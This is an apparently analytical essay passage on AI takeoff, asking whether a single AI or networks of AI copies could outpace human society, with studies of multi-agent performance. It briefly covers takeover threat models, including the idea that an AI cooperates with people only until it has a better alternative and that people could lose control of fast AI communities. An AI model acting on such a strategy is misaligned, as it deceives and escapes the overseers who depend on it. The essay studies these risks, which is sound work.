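Whether leaks would keep competitors close depends on how fast research is moving. Suppose leaks keep a rival six months behind the leader. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. For this reason, Ord warns that self-improving AI makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. To keep competitors close, leaks would have to speed up along with the research, and a company could slow them down by keeping its newest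 model for internal use.

*Disjunctive AI scenarios* summarises J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to improve everything about itself competes with a whole economy that is improving the same things, so it does better to specialise and buy the rest. This holds even for an AI that is better than people at everything. Suppose it is a thousand times as fast as people at design but only twice as fast at laboratory work. An hour in the laboratory saves two hours of human work but gives up design work that would take people a thousand hours, so the AI gains by paying people to run the experiments.

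Trading with people makes sense only while they are the best partners available. In an example from the same essay, a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human wants a task done. If another digital mind does it, the wait feels like an hour, but if a human does it, the wait feels like a month and a half. AIs would therefore come to trade mainly with each other, except when they needed something physical.

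Hall expected this too. He described a community of AIs that grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling about every seven months. His argument is a good reason to doubt that one AI would do everything alone, but he thought it was compatible with a fast takeoff by many AIs.

Vinding's argument about undocumented know-how implies that *s* is large, because an AI can't learn by trial and error, or by asking the people who know, as fast as it can think. Sotala argued that machines can learn such skills from recorded data, and also that firms would reorganise until the old skills no longer mattered. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, software stores the goods in an order that makes little sense to people and tells the workers where to go, so it didn't have to learn how an experienced worker would have arranged them.

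Replacing know-how, unlike copying it, requires no record of the old way of working, but it can be slow because someone has to rebuild the warehouse. Sotala also cited a 2016 rule of thumb that software needed at least 10 million labelled examples to match people at a task. Language models already trained on a great deal of text can often learn a new task from a few examples, so this obstacle is now smaller for work done in words or code, which includes most AI research. Undocumented know-how is therefore more likely to delay the spread of AI through factories and hospitals than to prevent rapid improvement in AI software.

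Chollet's argument is more general. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he says that if one part of a system keeps improving itself, other parts become bottlenecks and opposing forces arise. A growing empire has more soldiers to expand further, and an investor who makes money has more to invest, but neither grows without limit. He also says that human brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that people's environment limits what they achieve more than their intelligence does.

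Taken literally, this would mean that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast would not develop AI any sooner. That is hard to believe, because AI research consists largely of writing and checking programs. It is more plausible for medicine, where trials take years.

Yudkowsky replied that people look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy still grows exponentially and didn't run out of wheat in 1200. Economic history is good evidence that bottlenecks seldom last forever, but much weaker evidence that anyone can remove them quickly, since people have had more than eight centuries to deal with the ones that existed in 1200.

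*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, so they could advance quickly while drug development lagged. It adds that where experiments are unavoidable, AIs could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. They could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

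The paper's strongest reply is that better-designed experiments would yield more, since researchers now learn little from many of the experiments they run. Its claim about uneven progress is weaker, because even if rapid progress in mathematics raises the average for all fields, an inventor who needs a new material still has to wait for materials science. Slow fields hold back the others more when inventions often combine parts from both, as they seem to, judging by light bulbs and aeroplanes.

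### Slower, shared and safer are different conclusions

The arguments so far bear on whether progress will be slower overall, whether a single AI or company will lead, and whether people will be safer. These are separate questions. Progress could be slow, for example, and still leave one company in control. If the leader's capability grows by 30 per cent a year and its rivals' by 20 per cent, the leader is five times as capable after twenty years and about 55 times after fifty. A bottleneck that slows everyone equally would not close this gap. Only something that transfers the leader's gains to others, such as leaks, trade or the law, would close it.

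Progress could also be fast without a single leader, as in Hall's community of AIs. He didn't think this would be safe, writing that people couldn't oversee such a community in real time and that a "cultural revolution" could sweep through it within minutes. People could lose control of the community even if no member were a superintelligence that outdid all the others.

Spreading power among many AIs might help. One reader of *Disjunctive AI scenarios* suggested that a network of specialised AIs could police new ones. The network would also have made the easy improvements before a dangerous system appeared, so the newcomer would have no head start. Both suggestions depend on the existing AIs being willing to protect people. If the AIs had similar flaws, or gained more by cooperating with the newcomer, having many of them would offer little protection.

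Vinding thinks an AI's dependence on society would encourage peace, because working with people is the easiest way to gain the abilities of human society. Vadim Kosoy replied that an AI would cooperate only until it had prepared a better alternative. By then, people might no longer be able to change the outcome. On this view, the AI's dependence would give people more time, but that time would help only if someone recognised the danger while the AI still needed them.

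Speed can be dangerous even if no AI tries to take power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical in which the last century's history happens ten times as fast, while people think and talk at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Leaders would have too little time to think even if the discoveries behind such a crisis came from thousands of laboratories in many countries.

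Slower progress would give governments more time, and either slowing or speeding up research now could help bring that about. The same paper argues that if companies improved AI software faster today, less room for improvement would remain when AI took over the research, so the peak of the explosion would be less abrupt. But the explosion would also begin sooner, leaving governments fewer years to prepare.

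## Whether one AI system can do the work of a whole network

The fourth premise treats an AI as a single node, though it could consist of many communicating programs. When another reader raised this in 2015, the commenter in *Argument for a powerful AI being unlikely* assumed that each program would have to be sentient to form concepts, and doubted that anyone could afford the hardware for even one city of such beings.

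Someone replied that a single graphics chip could already simulate 10 billion synapses, the connections between brain cells, at the speed of a brain, and would manage 100 billion within a few years. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so matching one brain would take a thousand of those future chips, and matching a city of a million people would take a billion. By that count the commenter was right about the cost, but useful AI turned out to need much less than a simulated brain. The largest language models have a few trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and companies already run many copies of them.

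In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky says it makes little difference to outsiders whether they face a hundred agents or one, as long as the whole behaves coherently. For takeoff, coherence seems the right test of whether a million copies count as one AI. Copies that work towards one goal for one owner can pull ahead of the world together, while copies that serve different customers with different aims are more like a growth in population.

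### Which human limits an AI shares

People need one another partly because each person remembers little, dies early, talks slowly, takes decades to teach and can't copy what is in their head. An AI might escape some of these limits but not others.

Slow speech is the easiest to measure. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that human languages all convey about 39 bits of information per second. This rate is the information in a syllable multiplied by the number of syllables per second, as CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains. A syllable carries 5 bits if it is one of 32 equally likely syllables, and 8 bits if it is one of 256. The 17 languages in the study fall between 5 and 8 bits per syllable. To reach 39 bits per second, speakers need nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits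 each, or about five at 8 bits each.

Someone who talked for 2,000 hours a year throughout a 45-year career would convey about 1.6 gigabytes at this rate. An ordinary one-gigabit network link can carry that in 13 seconds. The comparison somewhat understates how much people convey, because computer files contain a lot of predictable material that the 39 bits leave out. AI agents also mostly write to each other in ordinary language, so they too must put what they know into words, but they read much faster than people and have other ways to share it.

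Memory is a more mixed case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among the advantages of digital minds over biological ones that language models can take in several books within seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. However, their parameters stay fixed after training, and they can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. Today's AI systems therefore know far more than any person but have trouble adding to what they know, which is a serious weakness in an inventor. The report describes learning on the job as an open problem that many researchers are trying to solve.

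People spend much of their short lives learning. Henrich said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that in the hunting societies anthropologists have studied, men run fastest in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40, and 18-year-olds don't yet bring home enough to feed themselves. A society has to repeat this long apprenticeship with every child. If 100,000 scientists each need 20 years of education, that is two million years of study. A company trains a model once, and after that each further copy needs only the computing power to run it.

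The last limit, that nobody can copy a brain, doesn't apply to software. A copy of an AI can include its parameters and everything in its memory. Copies of the same model can also pool what they learn, because developers can average the changes that learning makes to each copy and apply the result to all of them. Training already works much like this. Thousands of chips process different parts of the data and combine their results into one model, so it is hard to say whether one learner or thousands processed the data.

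### One large learner or many small ones

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that an AI would need others less than a person does. He starts from the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which the burden of a brain grows with the square of its size. If learning *n* things in one brain takes *n*² units of resources, learning ten things takes 100 units. Ten brains that learn one thing each use only 10 units in total, plus whatever sharing requires. If the resources needed are instead proportional to *n*, one brain can learn all ten things with 10 units and doesn't need to share. The table assumes that sharing takes 2 units per brain.

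| Things to learn | One brain, cost grows as *n*² | One brain, cost grows as *n* | One brain for each thing, plus sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Shah thought that AI was closer to the proportional case and that, unlike people, an AI need not age and die. He expected AI systems to learn from others so they could use what humans already know. He thought developers who wanted to go beyond that knowledge would do better to improve how well a single system learns on its own.

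The squared cost supports sharing less directly than the table suggests. In the simulation, an agent's brain has to be large enough to hold everything the agent knows, whether discovered or copied. Ten agents who tell each other everything therefore all need brains of size ten, at a cost of 100 each. They reduce this cost only if each keeps one specialty and asks the others when necessary. So the squared cost favours specialists who consult each other over agents who all learn the same things. Henrich says that human brains have been shrinking for 10,000 years, possibly because people began to specialise, and that ants in specialised castes also have smaller brains.

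A squared cost doesn't rule out large brains in solitary animals either. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* points out that the same model allows large brains in animals that learn alone, and tests this on octopuses and their relatives. Whether a large brain is an advantage depends on what there is to learn as well as on the cost.

Shah's assumption is about right for running an AI model, since doubling the number of parameters roughly doubles the computing power needed per word. It is less accurate for training, which requires computing power roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. Developers get the best results by increasing both together. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much data needs about a hundred times as much computing power, which looks like the squared curve. But size and data don't directly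 measure how many things a model has learned, because learning one thing often makes another easier. For example, a model already trained on French needs less text to learn Spanish.

Even if the squared curve is correct, it matters less for software than for animals. If training a model in ten subjects takes 100 units of resources, a thousand copies still take only 100 in total, or 0.1 each, because the copies need no further training. A thousand people who learned all ten subjects would each need 100. Developers can also divide the labour within a model. A design called a mixture of experts has many parts but uses only a few of them for each word, so the model can grow much larger without a matching rise in computation. If specialising takes fewer resources, the owner of an AI can build the specialists into the system and does not need a network of outsiders.

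### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky uses two examples from games to support the view that one mind can outdo a network. One is Kasparov against the World, a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a team of thousands online. The team had four chess masters as advisers, chose each move by vote, and lost after 62 moves. Yudkowsky infers that beating a thousand brains does not take a thousand times as much brain. He blames the team's inefficiency on human speech, which he considers too slow to join many brains into one.

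The game was closer than this summary suggests, and the team almost certainly played much better than its average member could have. Slow speech is only one possible reason for the defeat. A thousand weak players may find few good moves that four masters miss, and a vote gives the weak players as much influence as the strong ones. If these were the main problems, faster communication would not have prevented the defeat.

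Kasparov's win against a network of thousands counts against the 2015 commenter's view. It also counts against the idea that enough copies of an ordinary AI would amount to a superintelligence, because a million copies of a mediocre chess player might lose to Kasparov too, however fast they exchanged thoughts.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned without people

The other example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from a large collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and improved by repeating the same cycle.

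1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. The program uses these estimates to search through possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. It plays a whole game against itself in this way.
4. The network then learns to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of the game. This makes the next search better.

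AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by playing 4.9 million games against itself, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. It had rediscovered on its own what Go players had learned over many centuries and gone beyond it, which counts against the commenter's claim that lone intelligence is almost a contradiction in terms. Yudkowsky notes that not even John von Neumann could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten the world's masters.

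"Lone" needs some qualification, though. A person who played three games a day would need about 4,500 years to play AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games. In Henrich's model of skill, a large population helps because it makes many attempts, and AlphaGo Zero made as many as a population would. Ten million people could play the same number of games in a week if each played once. But only the two players and perhaps a few onlookers would learn from each game, while the same network learned from all of AlphaGo Zero's games. The result supports the idea that progress depends on many attempts and good sharing, and contradicts only the assumption that the attempts have to come from different minds.

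Go's fixed rules and clear score also make it unusually well suited to this method, because a computer can simulate a game exactly, in almost no time and without materials. Most research aims to discover the rules, and each trial takes time and materials. If each of the 4.9 million trials had taken a day at a laboratory bench, running them on a thousand benches would have taken more than 13 years.

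Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is special. He sees no sharp line between Go and more general problems, and points out that human civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since there were no aliens to learn from. This is true, but people learned by trying things out in a world where results often come slowly, and it took them many thousands of years. A faster learner would have saved much of that time, but would still have had to wait for crops to grow.

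The clear score that games provide may be the hardest thing to replace in other fields. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody knows how to build a practical test of general ability above the human level, and feedback on open-ended goals such as scientific progress is rare. One AI can grade another, but the AI being graded will then learn the grader's mistakes too. Formal mathematics comes closest to Go, because software can check every step of a proof. This probably helps explain why several of the recent AI achievements the DeepMind team lists are mathematical.

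### A country in a data centre

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the many-copies reply its best-known name, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Each would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, either on its own task or together with the others. Amodei therefore completely rejected the fourth premise. Yet he expected this country to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, about ten times the normal pace. He attributed the limit to factors such as slow experiments and missing data. By the bottleneck formula, these would have to take up about a tenth of the work.

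Genewein and colleagues treat a collective of AIs as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with larger models, new kinds of AI and self-improving AI. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system should also need no more than about a tenth of that time. This demanding standard compares the AI with an organisation, as the 2015 commenter would have wanted.

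A company could run the number of AIs needed if the report's trends continue. The report estimates that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year, because each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much chip performance, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Suppose a company can run 1,000 AIs that are each as good and as fast as a human expert. At that rate, it could run 200,000 after about two years and four months. If their work simply adds up, they could do in one year what 20,000 experts do in ten.

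It is doubtful that the copies' work simply adds up, because some of the experts' ten years went on steps that had to be done in order, and ten times as many workers can't do those steps ten times as fast. The copies would also have to think faster or take fewer wrong turns. The DeepMind team expects a group to achieve more than the sum of its members' work, because members can specialise and so do things together that none of them could do alone. But it also reports that specialisation in present AI groups is often superficial. Developers give copies of one model different instructions, and the gains come mostly from working in parallel.

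### What copies might lack

Suppose ten researchers each solve half of a set of hard problems. If their failures are independent, all ten will fail on only one problem in 1,024. If they are copies that fail on the same problems, the group will miss half of them, as a single copy would. Real groups fall between these two cases.

Human groups get much of their variety without trying, because no two people grow up the same way. According to Henrich, people are nine times as likely to patent in a narrow field, such as synthetic adhesives, if their parent of the same sex did. Among inventors living in New York, those from Silicon Valley are more likely to patent in computing and those from Boston in biotechnology. Copies of one AI have all had the same training. A company could train several models on different data, but it would have to pay for each training run, and even models from different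 companies often give similar answers.

Easy sharing makes this worse, because if all copies learn at once what any of them has learned, they soon know the same things, as people did in Smolla and Akçay's dense networks. The company has to choose how much to let the copies share, and limiting sharing to preserve variety gives up part of the advantage they have as software.

In the interview, Henrich said that AI held great potential for expanding the collective brain, but he worried about what it might leave out. Many innovations began as copying errors that turned out better than the original, and perfect copying would remove them. In his model of skill, a group whose copies are all perfect stops improving. He also pointed to the importance of chance meetings, mentioning a study that tracked mobile phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies cite each other's patents more often when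 their employees go to the same coffee shops. He thought that wars, pandemics and bad weather bring new information into human societies, and that a uniform system without such shocks might stagnate.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that an AI would not need chance meetings, because it could in effect meet everybody at once. To such a system, he said, we would look like the people cut off in Tasmania. This is a good answer for anything that people have written down, since chance meetings help mainly because nobody knows in advance whom to ask. Copying errors are also easy to replace, because a model can produce a thousand different answers to the same question, though it is hard to pick out the best one. The worry about shocks is harder to dismiss, because a system can't learn that the world has changed from variations it generates itself.

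Patel also thought AI could improve organisations. Nobody knows how to copy a successful company such as SpaceX, and most companies lose what made them good as people leave. If the employees were AIs, the owner could copy the whole company a thousand times and give each copy a different problem. Henrich found this interesting but pointed out that an organisation that works well now may not suit conditions ten years later. He accepted that keeping many different versions might solve this, and said he had no strong opinions on the subject. He still thought of AI as a tool for human groups, since people have things they care about and want to invent.

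### The costs of running a million minds

A large organisation of AIs would have to coordinate its members, as any company does. Genewein and colleagues expect this to be easier for AIs than for people. Human organisations need many layers of managers because no director can listen to everyone, whereas an AI in charge might almost literally talk to every employee.

If a million copies each sent the director a 100-word report every day, the reports would total 100 million words, or about a thousand books. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need nine months to read them, while an AI reading one book per second would need 17 minutes. But the director could not hold a thousand books in mind at once. It would have to summarise them in batches, which loses detail much as a human hierarchy does. The members can't all consult each other, because a million members form about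 500 billion pairs. Mistakes also spread quickly in such a group, and the DeepMind team lists chains of mutual persuasion among the dangers developers would have to guard against.

These costs would limit how large a group is worth running, but the fourth premise still fails. A company could stop adding copies once another would no longer help, and it would still have much more than a single node. The premise could hold in a different form only if the whole collective depended on something outside it.

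Forming new concepts may be one part of a network's work that a single AI system can't do. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, suggests that AI trained on human writing may be unable to get beyond human concepts, a hypothesis called the abstraction barrier in the report. In the report's thought experiment, a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but the text contains only what people knew before Newton. The model would have no calculus, law of gravitation or electromagnetism to work with. The team thinks it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

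That is probably right, but no reader of the time could have done it either. It took people more than two centuries, new mathematics and many new measurements. The thought experiment compares a model that can only read with a whole civilisation that could also observe. A fairer test would give the model telescopes and unlimited time. The report adds that even if Lerchner is right about single models, a large enough group of them might still become superintelligent.

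A single AI system would still need observations. The DeepMind team expects an AI to propose new laws of physics at digital speed but to confirm them only as fast as chemical reactions run and matter moves. A million copies can plan experiments in a million ways, but they have to take turns running them if they share one laboratory.

Another reader of the 2015 comment pointed out that an AI would not be alone, because it would have access to humanity. That access would make the contest less equal. A company's copies could draw on the human network as well as their own, reading everything the rest of the world published, while the rest of the world would see only what the company chose to release. Outsiders could still slow the copies down by withholding unpublished raw data and working methods, or time on a machine.

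## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

Running many copies of one AI helps a company invent things only if the copies achieve more together than one copy could with the same resources. A fair experiment therefore has to give a single agent as much computation as the whole group. Otherwise, the group might do better only because it used more computation. Researchers usually measure computation in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

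### Debate inside a single model

A single AI may be able to hold a discussion with itself. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and it often reads like a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of mind. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares chains of thought from two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with the answers of ordinary models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. The ordinary models included DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base as DeepSeek-R1.

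Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each text and counted four signs of conversation: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts and reconciliations. It then estimated the number of speakers in each text, described each one's personality and expertise, and assigned every word to one of them. In the text for a chemistry problem, it found five speakers, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. After an adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's texts were 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts of perspective.

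To check this method, the researchers gave Gemini the transcripts of 1,196 public debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers and 69 per cent in debates with four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show how often Gemini would split one person's thinking aloud into several voices.

The researchers then tested whether conversation improves reasoning by altering the internal activity of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They used a tool that breaks this activity into 32,768 features, each of which becomes active in particular contexts. One feature is active around expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and about two thirds of its activity occurs in conversations. The researchers gave the model 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy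 rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent when they strengthened the feature, and fell to 23.8 per cent when they suppressed it.

A sceptic could reply that the model only imitates the form of dialogue and that something else improves its answers. The experiment partly supports this. Strengthening the surprise feature raised accuracy by 28 percentage points, but strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature raised it by only 4 points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind, so conversation in general explains little of the gain. People often express surprise just before they check something, and with the surprise feature strengthened, the model checked its results against the target almost six more times per puzzle. This extra checking may have improved the answers, and a lone thinker can check a sum without imagining anyone else.

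However, in their statistical analysis, the researchers attribute only about a fifth of the gain to more checking and planning. That analysis can include only the behaviours they counted, and they did not adjust the accuracy figures for how long the model reasoned.

Kim and colleagues also ran training experiments. They rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, only for correct and correctly formatted answers, and its reasoning still became more conversational. They then gave other copies preliminary training on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers. After 40 steps of the reward training, the dialogue group reached 38 per cent accuracy and the monologue group 28 per cent. With another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. But the dialogues may have contained more mistakes and corrections than the monologues. If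 so, the models may have learned from them to correct themselves, whether or not a second speaker made the corrections. A Qwen model with no preliminary training eventually caught up.

Evans and colleagues, two of whom worked on this study, write that conversation causally accounts for the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the study's interventions used small models on number puzzles and spotting false headlines. For DeepSeek-R1 and harder problems, the study found only a correlation between conversational reasoning and accuracy. It leaves open whether these texts are discussions among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

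Both interpretations weaken the case that an AI needs colleagues. Whether reasoning improves because of the debate or only because of the checking, one model can do either by itself. Colleagues would still be useful for what they know. All the voices in a chain of thought come from the same model and draw on the same training data, so none of them can add the results of an experiment that the model has no information about.

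### One agent or several

Experiments with separate agents have had mixed results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), a different team whose first author is also called Kim, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the best of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group, whose members worked separately, debated with each other, reported to a coordinating agent, or combined debate with a coordinator. The table gives average success rates.

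| Task | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Groups gained most in financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent can read company filings while another looks at news and regulation, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A group had one agent research the recipe and another check supplies that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages. Over all six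 tasks, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

Extra computation may partly explain the financial result. The team says it gave single agents and groups the same number of tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. But going by its figures for successes per thousand tokens, groups whose members communicated used roughly three to five times as many tokens as single agents. If so, the groups' losses are stronger evidence than their gains, because they lost despite the extra computation. The groups whose members worked separately are also a poor test of what many attempts can achieve, because the system joined their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.

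Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled computation more strictly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two Gemini 2.5 models on questions that require linking several facts. They gave a single agent and five kinds of group the same limit on thinking tokens. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent answered 41.8 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and the best kind of group, a debate, answered 38.8 per cent. With 10,000, the single agent scored 42.6 per cent and the best kind of group scored 42.3 per cent, effectively a tie. Groups were ahead only with a limit of 100 tokens, too few for either to reason usefully.

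Single agents usually stopped before reaching the limits. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as much visible reasoning as a group of its copies but answered more of the harder questions correctly.

Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that a group makes from *C*. Writing *I*(*Y*; *X*) for the amount of information that *X* gives about *Y*, we have

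*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

because summarising or rewriting something can't add information about the answer. This is known as the data processing inequality. It follows that a perfect reasoner with *C* would do at least as well as a perfect reasoner with *M*.

The inequality is sound, but it ignores the work of solving a problem and assumes that the single agent has access to everything the group knows. A mathematical problem already contains all the information needed to solve it, and the difficulty is in doing that work. The assumption about access fails for scientists who have run different experiments. It also fails for copies of an AI in different laboratories if they haven't yet shared their results.

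Real models also use *C* imperfectly, so a group can sometimes do better than a single agent. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the text given to Qwen3-30B with random words. A single agent did better than a chain of agents that passed messages to each other when 30 per cent of the text was replaced, but the chain did better at 70 per cent. Dividing the work seems to help when a single agent can no longer separate useful material from misleading material.

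How people design the group matters too. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues tested six systems that design groups of agents automatically, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, software bugs and web research. For comparison, one model answered each question five times, and its most common answer was used. This usually did better than the groups, even though they used more computation and cost up to ten times as much. The groups gained much only on very hard mathematics problems.

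This compares two ways of using many attempts. The five attempts come from one model, but they are as separate as five people who answer without talking and then vote. The result is evidence against the value of elaborate conversation between agents, and it agrees with Henrich's model of skill, in which more attempts help a group.

The same study found that a group designed by experts could beat the vote on a task made for groups. The task was to search tables of share prices over 30 days and work out which of several investors first reached a target profit. The experts assigned separate agents to each investor, one to find the figures and another to do the calculations. This worked well with most of the models but not with GPT-4o. Ordinary code assigned the work and determined which investor had won, so part of the success came from the code rather than from the agents' cooperation.

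*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) found that groups of agents did much worse than single agents at customer service. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 simulated conversations about airlines, shopping and telephone problems with six smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the group, one agent planned and talked to the customer, a second used the database, and a third advised on company policy. They capped the number of tokens the group could write, based on how many the single agent had used. The group's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's, with a 95 per cent interval of 12 to 44 points. In the two cases where earlier work predicted that the group would do better, removing the cap at best let it match the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

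The experiment partly tested a faulty design. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of its instructions to make changes. Yang and Shi had promised in advance to fix such a fault and rerun the tests. They built the fix but acknowledge that they did not repeat the full experiment. The result is good evidence that dividing a single conversation among agents can hurt performance, but we can't infer much from the size of the loss about better-designed groups.

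### Whether able agents need less company

Kim, Gu and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to help if one agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time, and tends to hurt if it succeeds more often. On the software and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 15 out of 16 combinations of model and task. This would matter for a superintelligence because it suggests that more capable agents gain less from working with others.

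The result of 15 out of 16 is weaker evidence than it seems. The team used only 20 problems for each combination, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Part of the pattern also comes from how the gain is calculated, as Yang and Shi explain. The gain is the group's score minus the single agent's score, so a lucky high score for the single agent automatically lowers the gain. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's ability on other tasks. They found no clear relation between ability and gain, but their margin of error was too wide to rule out a strong one.

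Other evidence suggests that groups need capable members. Jwalapuram and colleagues found the gains in mathematics only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models they tested. In Derex and Boyd's totem game, people likewise gained far more from working in groups than random bots did.

These findings can all be true, because most tests of AI have a maximum score. An agent that already solves 80 per cent of the problems can gain at most 20 points by working with others, and any misunderstanding between them could make it lose some of the 80. In the totem game, each invention made further inventions possible, so able groups still had a lot to gain. Research is more like the totem game, since a scientist who can solve today's problems moves on to harder ones. The 45 per cent rule concerns how hard a task is for a particular agent, and even a superintelligence would find some problems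 hard.

The need to communicate also limits close cooperation. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that the number of turns a group needed grew faster than the number of agents. One agent took about 7 turns per task, and their fitted curve predicts about 157 for a group of ten, one more than the largest group they tested. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. Copies of an AI could avoid most of this communication by working on different problems and sharing only the results.

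### Invention games and shared platforms

The tests so far used problems with fixed answers, so groups had little opportunity to build on their own discoveries. The browser game Little Alchemy 2 provides that opportunity. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them in pairs to make new elements, which they can combine again. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), which compares single language models with people in this game, reports that 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs work. A player who had all 720 elements and chose pairs at random would need about 75 attempts to find each one that works.

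In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) had groups of language models play the game and share information about what they had done. Groups whose connections changed over time did better than groups in which everyone was always connected. This fits the idea that too much sharing leads everyone to try the same things. But the study compared two kinds of group, so this result doesn't show that a group outperforms one model with the same total number of attempts.

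The game is also an uncertain test of invention. Its recipes follow familiar relationships between things, so knowledge of the world helps a lot. Players have also published the recipes online, and these may be in a model's training data. A model could therefore do well from memory. Even a model that discovered every element would have found nothing that people didn't already know.

*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) turns the game into a tool for studying how groups should share information. Its simulated agents make choices roughly as people do, and small programs determine what they pass on, depending on the state of the game. A group's score is the number of different elements that at least one member has found, so ten agents who find the same element score no more than one agent who finds it. This is the right measure for a company that wants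 copies of its AI to explore, but results from agents that imitate people may not apply to those copies.

Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network where AI agents interact outside the laboratory, as an early glimpse of the mixed society they expect. They give no evidence that the agents there build on each other's work. Many posts and replies would not show this, since people can talk for years without inventing anything. The evidence would need to show that later agents reuse earlier agents' results and achieve more than similar agents that never saw them.

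### How alike the agents are

A second agent adds little if it fails on the same problems as the first. Tran and Kiela gave 1,175 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, once as a single agent and once as a chain of agents, and their results can be used to measure how often copies of one model fail on the same problems.

| Result | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 265 |
| Only the single agent correct | 124 |
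| Only the chain of agents correct | 72 |
| Both wrong | 714 |

The single agent answered 33 per cent correctly. Choosing the correct answer whenever either method found it would have given 39 per cent, so the second method could add at most 6 percentage points. Both methods were wrong on 714 questions, compared with about 560 if their failures had been independent. Some of this overlap must come from questions that are hard for any model, not from using copies of one model, but the result still shows that two attempts by one model are worth less than two independent ones.

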